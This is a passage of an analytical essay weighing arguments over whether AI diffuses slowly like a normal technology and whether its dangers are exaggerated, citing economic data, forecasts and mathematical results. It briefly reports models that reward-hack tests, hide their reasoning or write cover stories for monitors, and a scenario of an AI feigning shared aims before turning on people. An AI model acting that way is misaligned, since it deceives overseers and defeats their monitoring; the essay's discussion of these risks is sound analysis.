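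Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. To show how a more complex model can go wrong, they cite a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A prediction would be useful before that point, when there is no prescription to go on.

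Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. A survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The paper reporting the survey contrasts the 40% figure with the 20% of adults who had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that counting users ignores how much each person uses the technology.

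Their main historical example for the last stage is the electrification of factories. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they write that nearly 40 years passed between the opening of Edison's first central power station and any visible effect on productivity. Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that factories before electrification were built around large central engines that drove the machinery through belts. Owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which brought large gains but also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained. Manufacturers could work out these changes only by experimenting.

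The comparison with AI is imperfect. A law firm can try a chatbot immediately, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild to get the full benefit of electricity. A chatbot can also advise the firm on how to reorganise, which a dynamo could not do. But the gains in David's case came from reorganising work, so a law firm that buys chatbots for its staff and changes nothing else has done roughly what a factory owner did by replacing only the engine.

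### What slow diffusion would give institutions

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis that a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. People can intervene at many points along the chain. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy a tool, and a regulator can demand more tests. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so the systems cannot remove them by improving their own design.

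Slow diffusion also lets people learn from accidents while they are still small. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers to curb trading. More recently, officials revoked the licence of Cruise, a company that had put self-driving cars on the road aggressively, and it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Officials acted without any general law on AI.

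Workers would benefit from the delay too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the price of whatever AI automates to fall and people to move to tasks AI cannot yet do, including supervising it. If that shift takes 30 years, much of it can happen as older workers retire and younger ones train for different jobs, but if it takes three, people in mid-career have to retrain all at once.

A slow spread would give institutions time to respond to AI, but they may not use it. The AI Futures Project lists climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as crises that people wish earlier generations had tackled. All four developed over decades, in full view of working institutions. Some effects of AI are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI companions and chatbots' harmful flattery of their users surprised most observers, and that they never meant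 "normal" to imply mundane or predictable.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 X released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and after it was restored, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Hospitals would not have behaved like this, but their caution did not slow X down.

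Individuals also adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as many doctors have done with ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. This use occasionally becomes public when a lawyer cites nonexistent cases generated by AI.

The project also objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use, pointing out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. In 2025, several news outlets reported that US officials might have used a chatbot to set tariffs on other countries, which the government denies. If they did, a single session would have been enough to affect much of the world's trade.

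Above all, the AI Futures Project thinks that three groups of adopters matter far more than the rest: AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they can quickly apply their newest models to research, where recursive self-improvement would begin. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the project's own scenario. The project concedes that robots and factories face higher barriers. It gives less weight to the example of self-driving cars, which it thinks took two decades because AI learned inefficiently from data. Some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, and the project thinks AI could also come to learn more efficiently.

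Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the objection about bold adopters. Among self-driving car companies the careful one won, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But regulators could punish Cruise, another self-driving company, because it needed a licence to operate. No comparable licence exists for a general chatbot or for a laboratory's internal use of its own models. Their essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it offers no answer on armed forces.

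The weakest part of the AI Futures Project's reply is its claim that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to get past other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The claim may be true, but it assumes superintelligence, whose arrival is in dispute. The rest of the reply does not depend on this claim. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, so one laboratory is already using AI far more intensively than the average employer.

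The two sides are partly describing different quantities. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is relevant to employment across the economy, which depends on how quickly the average adopter takes up AI. But a catastrophe could depend on a few unusually fast adopters, and an average doesn't show how fast they move.

### How widely and deeply people use AI in 2026

The research team behind the 2024 survey has repeated it every quarter. Its results appear in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, and the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. (The 45% for August 2024 is somewhat above the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor cited.)

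Workers use generative AI in a small but growing share of their hours. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, that share rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. By workers' own estimates, the time it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours. The starting figure of 4.1% was already above the 0.5% to 3.5% range in the 2025 essay, so comparing 6.3% with that range would exaggerate the growth.

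Both sides can cite these numbers. The share of assisted hours will reach half of all work hours in roughly eight years if it keeps growing by about 28% a year, but in about 35 years if it keeps growing by about 1.3 percentage points a year. The slower path would look much like electrification, and the other would be several times faster. The data cover less than two years, which is too short a period to tell which path AI will follow.

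The survey team calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Adoption has been slow among medical secretaries. Only 16.8% use AI, against the 61% that researchers would predict from the content of the job, and the team points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work. The figure for special education teachers supports the opposing view, since 70.9% use AI, about double the predicted rate. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs often find uses that nobody planned. People who have used AI for at least six months also apply it to more tasks, so use may deepen without any new invention.

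Companies seem to lag behind their staff in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a Census Bureau survey, in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work that November. The gap fits the claim that individuals bypass institutions, but it doesn't measure this cleanly, because a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000 in the Census figure. Large firms could have adopted AI for many workers while most small firms had not. Adoption by firms was also rising fast, by 68% in the year to September 2025.

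In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) tells an audience of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. This fairly describes the average worker, but not the AI laboratories.

### Growth, productivity and jobs

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, roughly 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that this construction boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. He estimates that the construction boom and the stock market boom that accompanied it have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy,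 which he warns in *What If?* can understate the size of effects.

These estimates are easy to misuse in the debate about diffusion because they measure the economic effects of companies building data centres and shareholders feeling richer, and leave out anything that people produce by using AI. An economy could have a huge building boom and little diffusion, or the reverse.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise it slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In a July interview, reported in Chinese in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he said that US productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. He said most firms were not yet using AI on any significant scale, some had become less productive while they worked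 out how to use it, and perhaps 10% had made large gains. He expected productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

By historical standards, 2.1% is respectable but not remarkable. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) gives an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute the recent improvement mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI's effect to become large eventually (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

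Other economists read the same statistics more optimistically. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no effect in the national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after the government revised the figures upwards. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's view that companies are entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms invest in a new technology and rises once they have learned to use it. But Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the Chinese interviewer that productivity growth had slowed in 2026.

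The question is hard to settle, and one reason may be that people overestimate what they gain from AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by two regional Federal Reserve banks in which executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures show. Workers may overestimate too. If they saved 2.2% of their hours and used that time as productively as the rest, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher, more than four times Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution.

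The figures on jobs look more dramatic. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring people rather than dismissing them.

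AI is only one possible cause, and the report also names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. The timing also raises some doubt, because the decline began about five months after ChatGPT launched, when few companies could have reorganised around it. Evidence about young workers points more directly to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

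Average effects can therefore be small even when one group suffers a sharp shock. This is compatible with slow diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. But it weakens the inference that institutions will have time to adapt. Unemployment insurance, for example, usually requires a work history, so it does little for a graduate who cannot find a first job.

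Economy-wide evidence up to late 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is a weak test of the disagreement. Four years after Edison's station opened, nobody could have predicted the later gains from electricity from the productivity statistics either. The AI Futures Project, whose forecast for self-improvement runs into the mid-2030s, never claimed that ordinary offices would transform first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call AI transformative but maintain that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also list the speed of diffusion among the questions that still need evidence.

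### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell also stresses continuity with the past, but compares AI with institutions more than with machines. His essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, develops ideas he shares with Cosma Shalizi, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. Markets and bureaucracies are already vast information-processing systems that no single person understands. A market condenses what millions of people know into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses messy lives into categories it can administer. Farrell thinks large language models condense written and visual culture in a similar way.

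Farrell borrows Shalizi's suggestion that the industrial revolution was the "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms human life beyond prediction. But Farrell argues that it is still going on, as a "Slow Singularity". New technology takes a long time to put into practice because it requires deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who will benefit.

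This explains slow diffusion differently from the four stages, which treat organisations mostly as obstacles to a new product. If Farrell is right, AI will also change the organisations, including the courts and agencies that are supposed to use the extra time. Existing law may not be enough even if AI follows the pattern of the industrial revolution. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants were dangerous until governments wrote new safety rules for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite all three as examples of races to the bottom that regulation can stop.

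### Attackers need not wait for anyone

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the diffusion argument does not cover misuse. Slow productivity growth or a low share of work hours that use AI assistance is therefore no evidence that misuse will also spread slowly.

Most of what slows the adoption of AI does not slow attackers. A criminal does not have to persuade a hospital board, satisfy a regulator or retrain 5,000 employees. Criminals can also use less reliable tools. A tool that works one time in 20 is useless for prescribing drugs, but a hacker who loses nothing by failing can make 20 independent attempts and have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). This reasoning applies to hacking and fraud, where attackers lose little when an attempt fails. It is much weaker for a biological attack, because each failure uses up materials and time, and the attacker may still need tacit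 knowledge.

Slow diffusion can even make misuse more dangerous. The people who defend hospitals and power companies work in large organisations, where budgets, procurement rules and old equipment slow the adoption of AI. These limits protect society from sudden economic change, but they also delay its defences.

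## The argument that AI danger is exaggerated

Slow diffusion offers little protection against attackers, or against what laboratories do with their own models. Critics of special control can accept this and still argue that the danger is exaggerated. Some say that superintelligence is a confused idea or a very distant prospect. Others say that AI companies spread fear because they profit from it, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, a company could profit from describing a real danger.

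A person can also think one danger is exaggerated and still take others seriously. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Someone who finds that scenario absurd may still want AI laboratories to test their models before release.

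### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack reasoning, perception, planning and much else into it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such language misdirects law and policy. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) argues that "superintelligence" has no operable meaning. Robbins was criticising a British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban superintelligence and regulate anything that might reasonably be expected to help build it, with punishments of up to life in prison. Vagueness is a serious fault in a criminal law, because developers have to know which work is illegal, but it matters less in a warning.

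Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that nobody can rank species or machines on a single scale of intelligence, and that we should measure power instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools now allow people to alter the climate. By that standard, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

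They allow exceptions where speed decides the outcome. In chess, for example, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they expect few important tasks to resemble chess, and they think people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes in many others. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

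The AI Futures Project replies with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The project writes that there is likewise no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

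The parody is effective against the claim that comparison needs a single scale. If one system is better than another at every task that matters, it is more capable however anyone weighs the tasks. Today's models are not better than people at every task that matters, since they have proved famous theorems but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The parody also doesn't answer the point about power, because a jumbo jet is larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it.

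Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they treat capability leading to power and power leading to loss of control as separate steps. They want people to intervene at the first step by limiting what AI systems have the means to do. The AI Futures Project doubts that this can work for long, which is why it emphasizes alignment so heavily. Most of the dispute would therefore remain if both sides stopped using the word "superintelligence", and the project itself is unsure how much depends on the definition.

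The word "superintelligence" also sounds less alarming when it covers more than AI. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research maintains that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of human collectives, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He may be right, but people have needed constitutions and competition law to restrain some of those collectives, so the comparison is not obviously an argument against control.

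Another objection is that superintelligence is a coherent idea but nobody can build it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will improve themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. But an idea's age is poor evidence against it, and companies now try to measure the partial automation of AI research. Developers also routinely discover a model's abilities after training it, so it is not very reassuring that nobody knows how to build superintelligence.

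Newport is more persuasive about how current systems work. In an earlier essay, *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, he explains that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly gets the next action from a language model, carries it out and adds the result to its next request. He also warns against reading menace into the "reasoning" that a model writes before it answers. That text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a model trained on science fiction tends to produce science fiction when a prompt mentions that the model is an AI.

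Both points are fair, but the second is also a reason for concern. If frightening text is a poor guide to why an agent acted, so is reassuring text, and supervisors lose one of their main ways of monitoring agents. Even Newport favours government intervention, because he thinks the companies' obsession with superintelligence makes them reckless. He wants strong constraints on agents of this kind, enforced by stringent liability standards.

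The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the best humans have reached the limit. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began work that identified "superforecasters", who beat the previous best, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. An observer at each stage could have mistaken the current record for the limit. The project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may be closer to its maximum than most skills.

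### What the mathematical results show

Results in mathematics have since provided clearer evidence than forecasting. In his October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as problems that computer scientists think no fast method can solve. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

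These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only rearranges what people have already written. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that the construction in the proof was completely new. The results also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would surpass people by a wide margin in few fields, although mathematics is only one field and their specific prediction was about elections and persuasion.

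The Riemann proof fits their picture of a person working with AI, up to a point. Alpöge guided the approach until, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If that becomes common, a person will add little to an AI's work, just as a grandmaster now adds little to a chess program's play.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of danger. A proof checker can show immediately, and with little computation, whether an attempt has worked, so a model can fail thousands of times and learn from its few successes. Nobody is trying to stop it, and it needs no money, laboratory or allies. Seizing power or persuading an army to change sides differs in all these respects, so a system could excel at mathematics and still be unable to do either.

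The lesson applies best to other work that a computer can check easily. Attack code either breaks into the target machine or doesn't, so hacking is closer to mathematics than biology is. The 2026 results should therefore raise more concern about cyberattacks than about engineered diseases or an AI takeover.

How well a model's work can be checked also affects how far people can trust the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this method as a driver of recent progress, but adds that more capable models also get better at reward hacking, or gaming the test. Proof checkers leave little room for reward hacking, but most tests of ordinary work leave plenty. The training that makes models better at mathematics may therefore make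 them less honest as assistants.

### How forecasts have turned out

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that forecasters had mostly underestimated AI's progress, which counts against the claim that enthusiasts and alarmists were exaggerating it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

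Todd says he was also wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so that estimate was 28 years too late.

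"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The forecasts for programming and simple computer tasks were also fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is the most immediate danger.

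Older forecasts show no steady bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges that by 2023 their overall record was "just right". Some famous forecasts predicted much faster change than occurred. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has admitted he was wrong about how AI would affect radiologists' jobs. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected only small effects on employment and GDP by now.

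The charge of exaggeration is therefore false for AI's measured abilities since 2025 and has some truth for its effects on jobs. Neither finding settles how dangerous AI is. Pinker observes that 2027, the year *AI 2027* gave as most likely, was six weeks away when he wrote. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. However, the scenario's ending depends on an AI that pretends to share human aims and then turns on people, and a company's revenue is not evidence of whether that would happen.

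Sceptics sometimes cite past false alarms. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places fear of AI in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of oil. Its list also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which it contrasts with 7 million deaths from Covid-19. That warning is an odd example of a false alarm, because a pandemic did follow, even though the predicted toll was too high. A list of failed alarms is a reason to ask for evidence, but its compiler chose the cases, and someone could just as easily list ignored warnings that came true.

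### Who gains from frightening talk

Companies can profit from fear of AI. Frightening claims earn publicity and suggest to investors that the product is powerful. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Fear may also lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, for example, would cover the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's.

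James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that also justifies huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that saving humanity was never the aim. The episode does show that money can override a company's internal safeguards, which makes the situation worse if the technology is dangerous.

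The argument from motive also has conflicting versions. O'Sullivan believes the companies stand to avoid regulation if people fear AI, while others believe the companies want that fear to obtain regulation that hurts competitors. Both could be true of different companies or rules. But if a critic treats every policy a company supports as proof of the same motive, no evidence could refute that critic's theory.

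The industry also did not invent the fear of extinction by AI, although Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it a story imposed by the industry itself. O'Sullivan's own history traces the fear to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, then to a small group around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of these people were not selling chatbots. Newport, who is critical of the companies, says that the more he talks to sources close to them, the more he thinks sincere belief drives their irresponsible behaviour.

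Even a wholly cynical speaker may be right. Sinha recounts that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics. It was a piece of branding, and the field was real anyway. What a motive does is reduce the weight of the speaker's word. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds of danger by

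P(warning if there is danger) ÷ P(warning if there is none).

If a company would issue the warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener has learned nothing. That is a reason to ignore the company and look for other evidence. It is not a reason to think the product safe. Suppose instead that a speaker would lose something by giving the warning, and would do so with a probability of 10% if the danger were real and 2% if it were not. The ratio is then 5, and a listener who had put the danger at 10% should raise that to about 36%. (These numbers are invented, and the hard part is estimating the real ones.)

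### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Sinha reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A researcher who leaves a leading AI company gives up a well-paid job and influence over its models. The theory that such warnings are a sales pitch explains this poorly, since Coxon was no longer selling anything for Anthropic and had damaged its reputation.

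The sacrifice employees make when they resign over the danger of AI is good evidence that their fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. People who already feared AI were more likely to join a company that advertised its concern with safety, and they then worked among colleagues who shared the fear. Public resignations also over-represent the most worried employees, because those who think the danger is small have no reason to leave over it.

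More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models fear that executives will put profit before safety. The staff's suspicion about money supports the warnings about AI, because they think commercial pressure leads their employers to understate the danger in practice, whatever the companies say in public.

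These sources risked less by speaking than Coxon did, because Mills does not name them. They come from two rival companies and from outside both, so they are not simply one group of colleagues. Some may be repeating what they heard from others, but some know the unreleased models directly. They describe specific problems, such as models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them, and outside evaluators could check those claims if the companies gave them access.

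A headline about models too powerful to release is also excellent advertising. Mills reports that some people think the solution is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell access to selected products built on them. Only the companies would then have a very valuable tool, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company's self-interest is more relevant to judging this remedy than to judging whether the danger exists, so lawmakers can believe its account of a hazard and still distrust the remedy it prefers.

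Chipmakers and developers of open-weight models stand to lose sales if governments adopt strict controls, so their statements that the danger is small deserve the same suspicion.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply, discusses the editorial among other attempts to set the subject aside. O'Sullivan makes the fullest recent case for the editorial's side. He argues that officials debating future systems neglect warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by algorithms and Palestinians whose neighbourhoods are targeted by automated weapons. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also thinks that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed political and economic dangers,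 although he expects that AI's impact could be unlike that of earlier automation.

Attention to one harm reduces attention to another when the two need different remedies but draw on the same limited resource, such as a legislature's time, a regulator's staff or a foundation's grants. Citizens, however, may be able to worry about one harm without worrying less about the other.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of the argument about citizens in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and those who read apocalyptic headlines still worried about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered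 their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

That wording is suitably cautious, because reading a few headlines is unlike years of press coverage, and the participants did not have to divide a budget or choose which bill to debate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result to support its view that people should generally presume claims of distraction are false. That presumption seems reasonable for public opinion, but it doesn't follow for a parliamentary committee with only three free afternoons before the summer recess.

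O'Sullivan rightly looks to governments for evidence. He points out that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain built an institute around extreme risks. Yet by his own account the order also dealt with civil rights, competition and labour, and the EU's AI Act regulates present harms alongside speculative ones. These cases show that one law can address both kinds of harm. To show that concern about extreme risks displaces concern about present harms, he would need an example such as a workplace surveillance bill that failed because its sponsors had moved on to superintelligence.

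Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, worries more about enforcement than attention. He argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine and commerce, and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle them. He quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from existing laws. But in the same passage, Khan says that governments can and must pursue new efforts while enforcing existing laws. Her warning is about officials who use the prospect of a new law as an excuse not to enforce current ones, and they can avoid that without giving up the new law.

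Exaggeration can also do harm in ways other than distraction. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. This danger seems real, but ordinary sales claims explain it better than warnings of extinction do. A warning that AI could cause human extinction is unlikely to persuade a hospital to buy a diagnostic tool.

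Some remedies could serve both concerns. Liability for what agents do would protect a small firm from a careless deployment this year and give developers a reason to restrain more capable agents later. Campaigners also have a practical reason to link the two. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* finds that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. Robbins likewise found that, until now, AI had not featured in a regular British survey that asks people, without prompting, what issues worry them.

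## The argument that the dangerous information is already available

Language models learn mostly from published text, so a model's answer to a dangerous question usually also exists in a textbook, a journal or an online forum. Some critics of special control conclude that restricting the model protects nobody, because an attacker who can't ask a chatbot will use a search engine. This argument disputes only premise 2, that AI adds to what people can do without it.

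The argument infers what people can do from what information is available, and that inference needs defending. Instructions help only a person who can understand them, notice what they leave out and carry them out. A student who owns every textbook on a subject can still learn more from a tutor who knows only what is in them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes this point about biology, where AI could lower the barriers to misuse without advancing the science, by reducing the expertise that people need to use existing tools.

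### The bomb-making bill of 1995

Americans had much the same dispute about the early internet. Within hours of the bombing that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, somebody posted the recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law against distributing such instructions. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) describes the draft a little more narrowly, as punishing anyone who had reason to know that the information could help someone make a bomb. In practice that covers nearly everyone who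 publishes it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said the draft would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb.

Opponents argued that anyone could learn to make a bomb from an encyclopedia. Feinstein replied that encyclopedic information differs from instruction, and that computers could spread instructions within minutes. Her distinction between information and instruction is a stronger argument against AI than it was against websites, because a chatbot, unlike a web page, can adapt its instructions to a person's equipment and explain what they did wrong.

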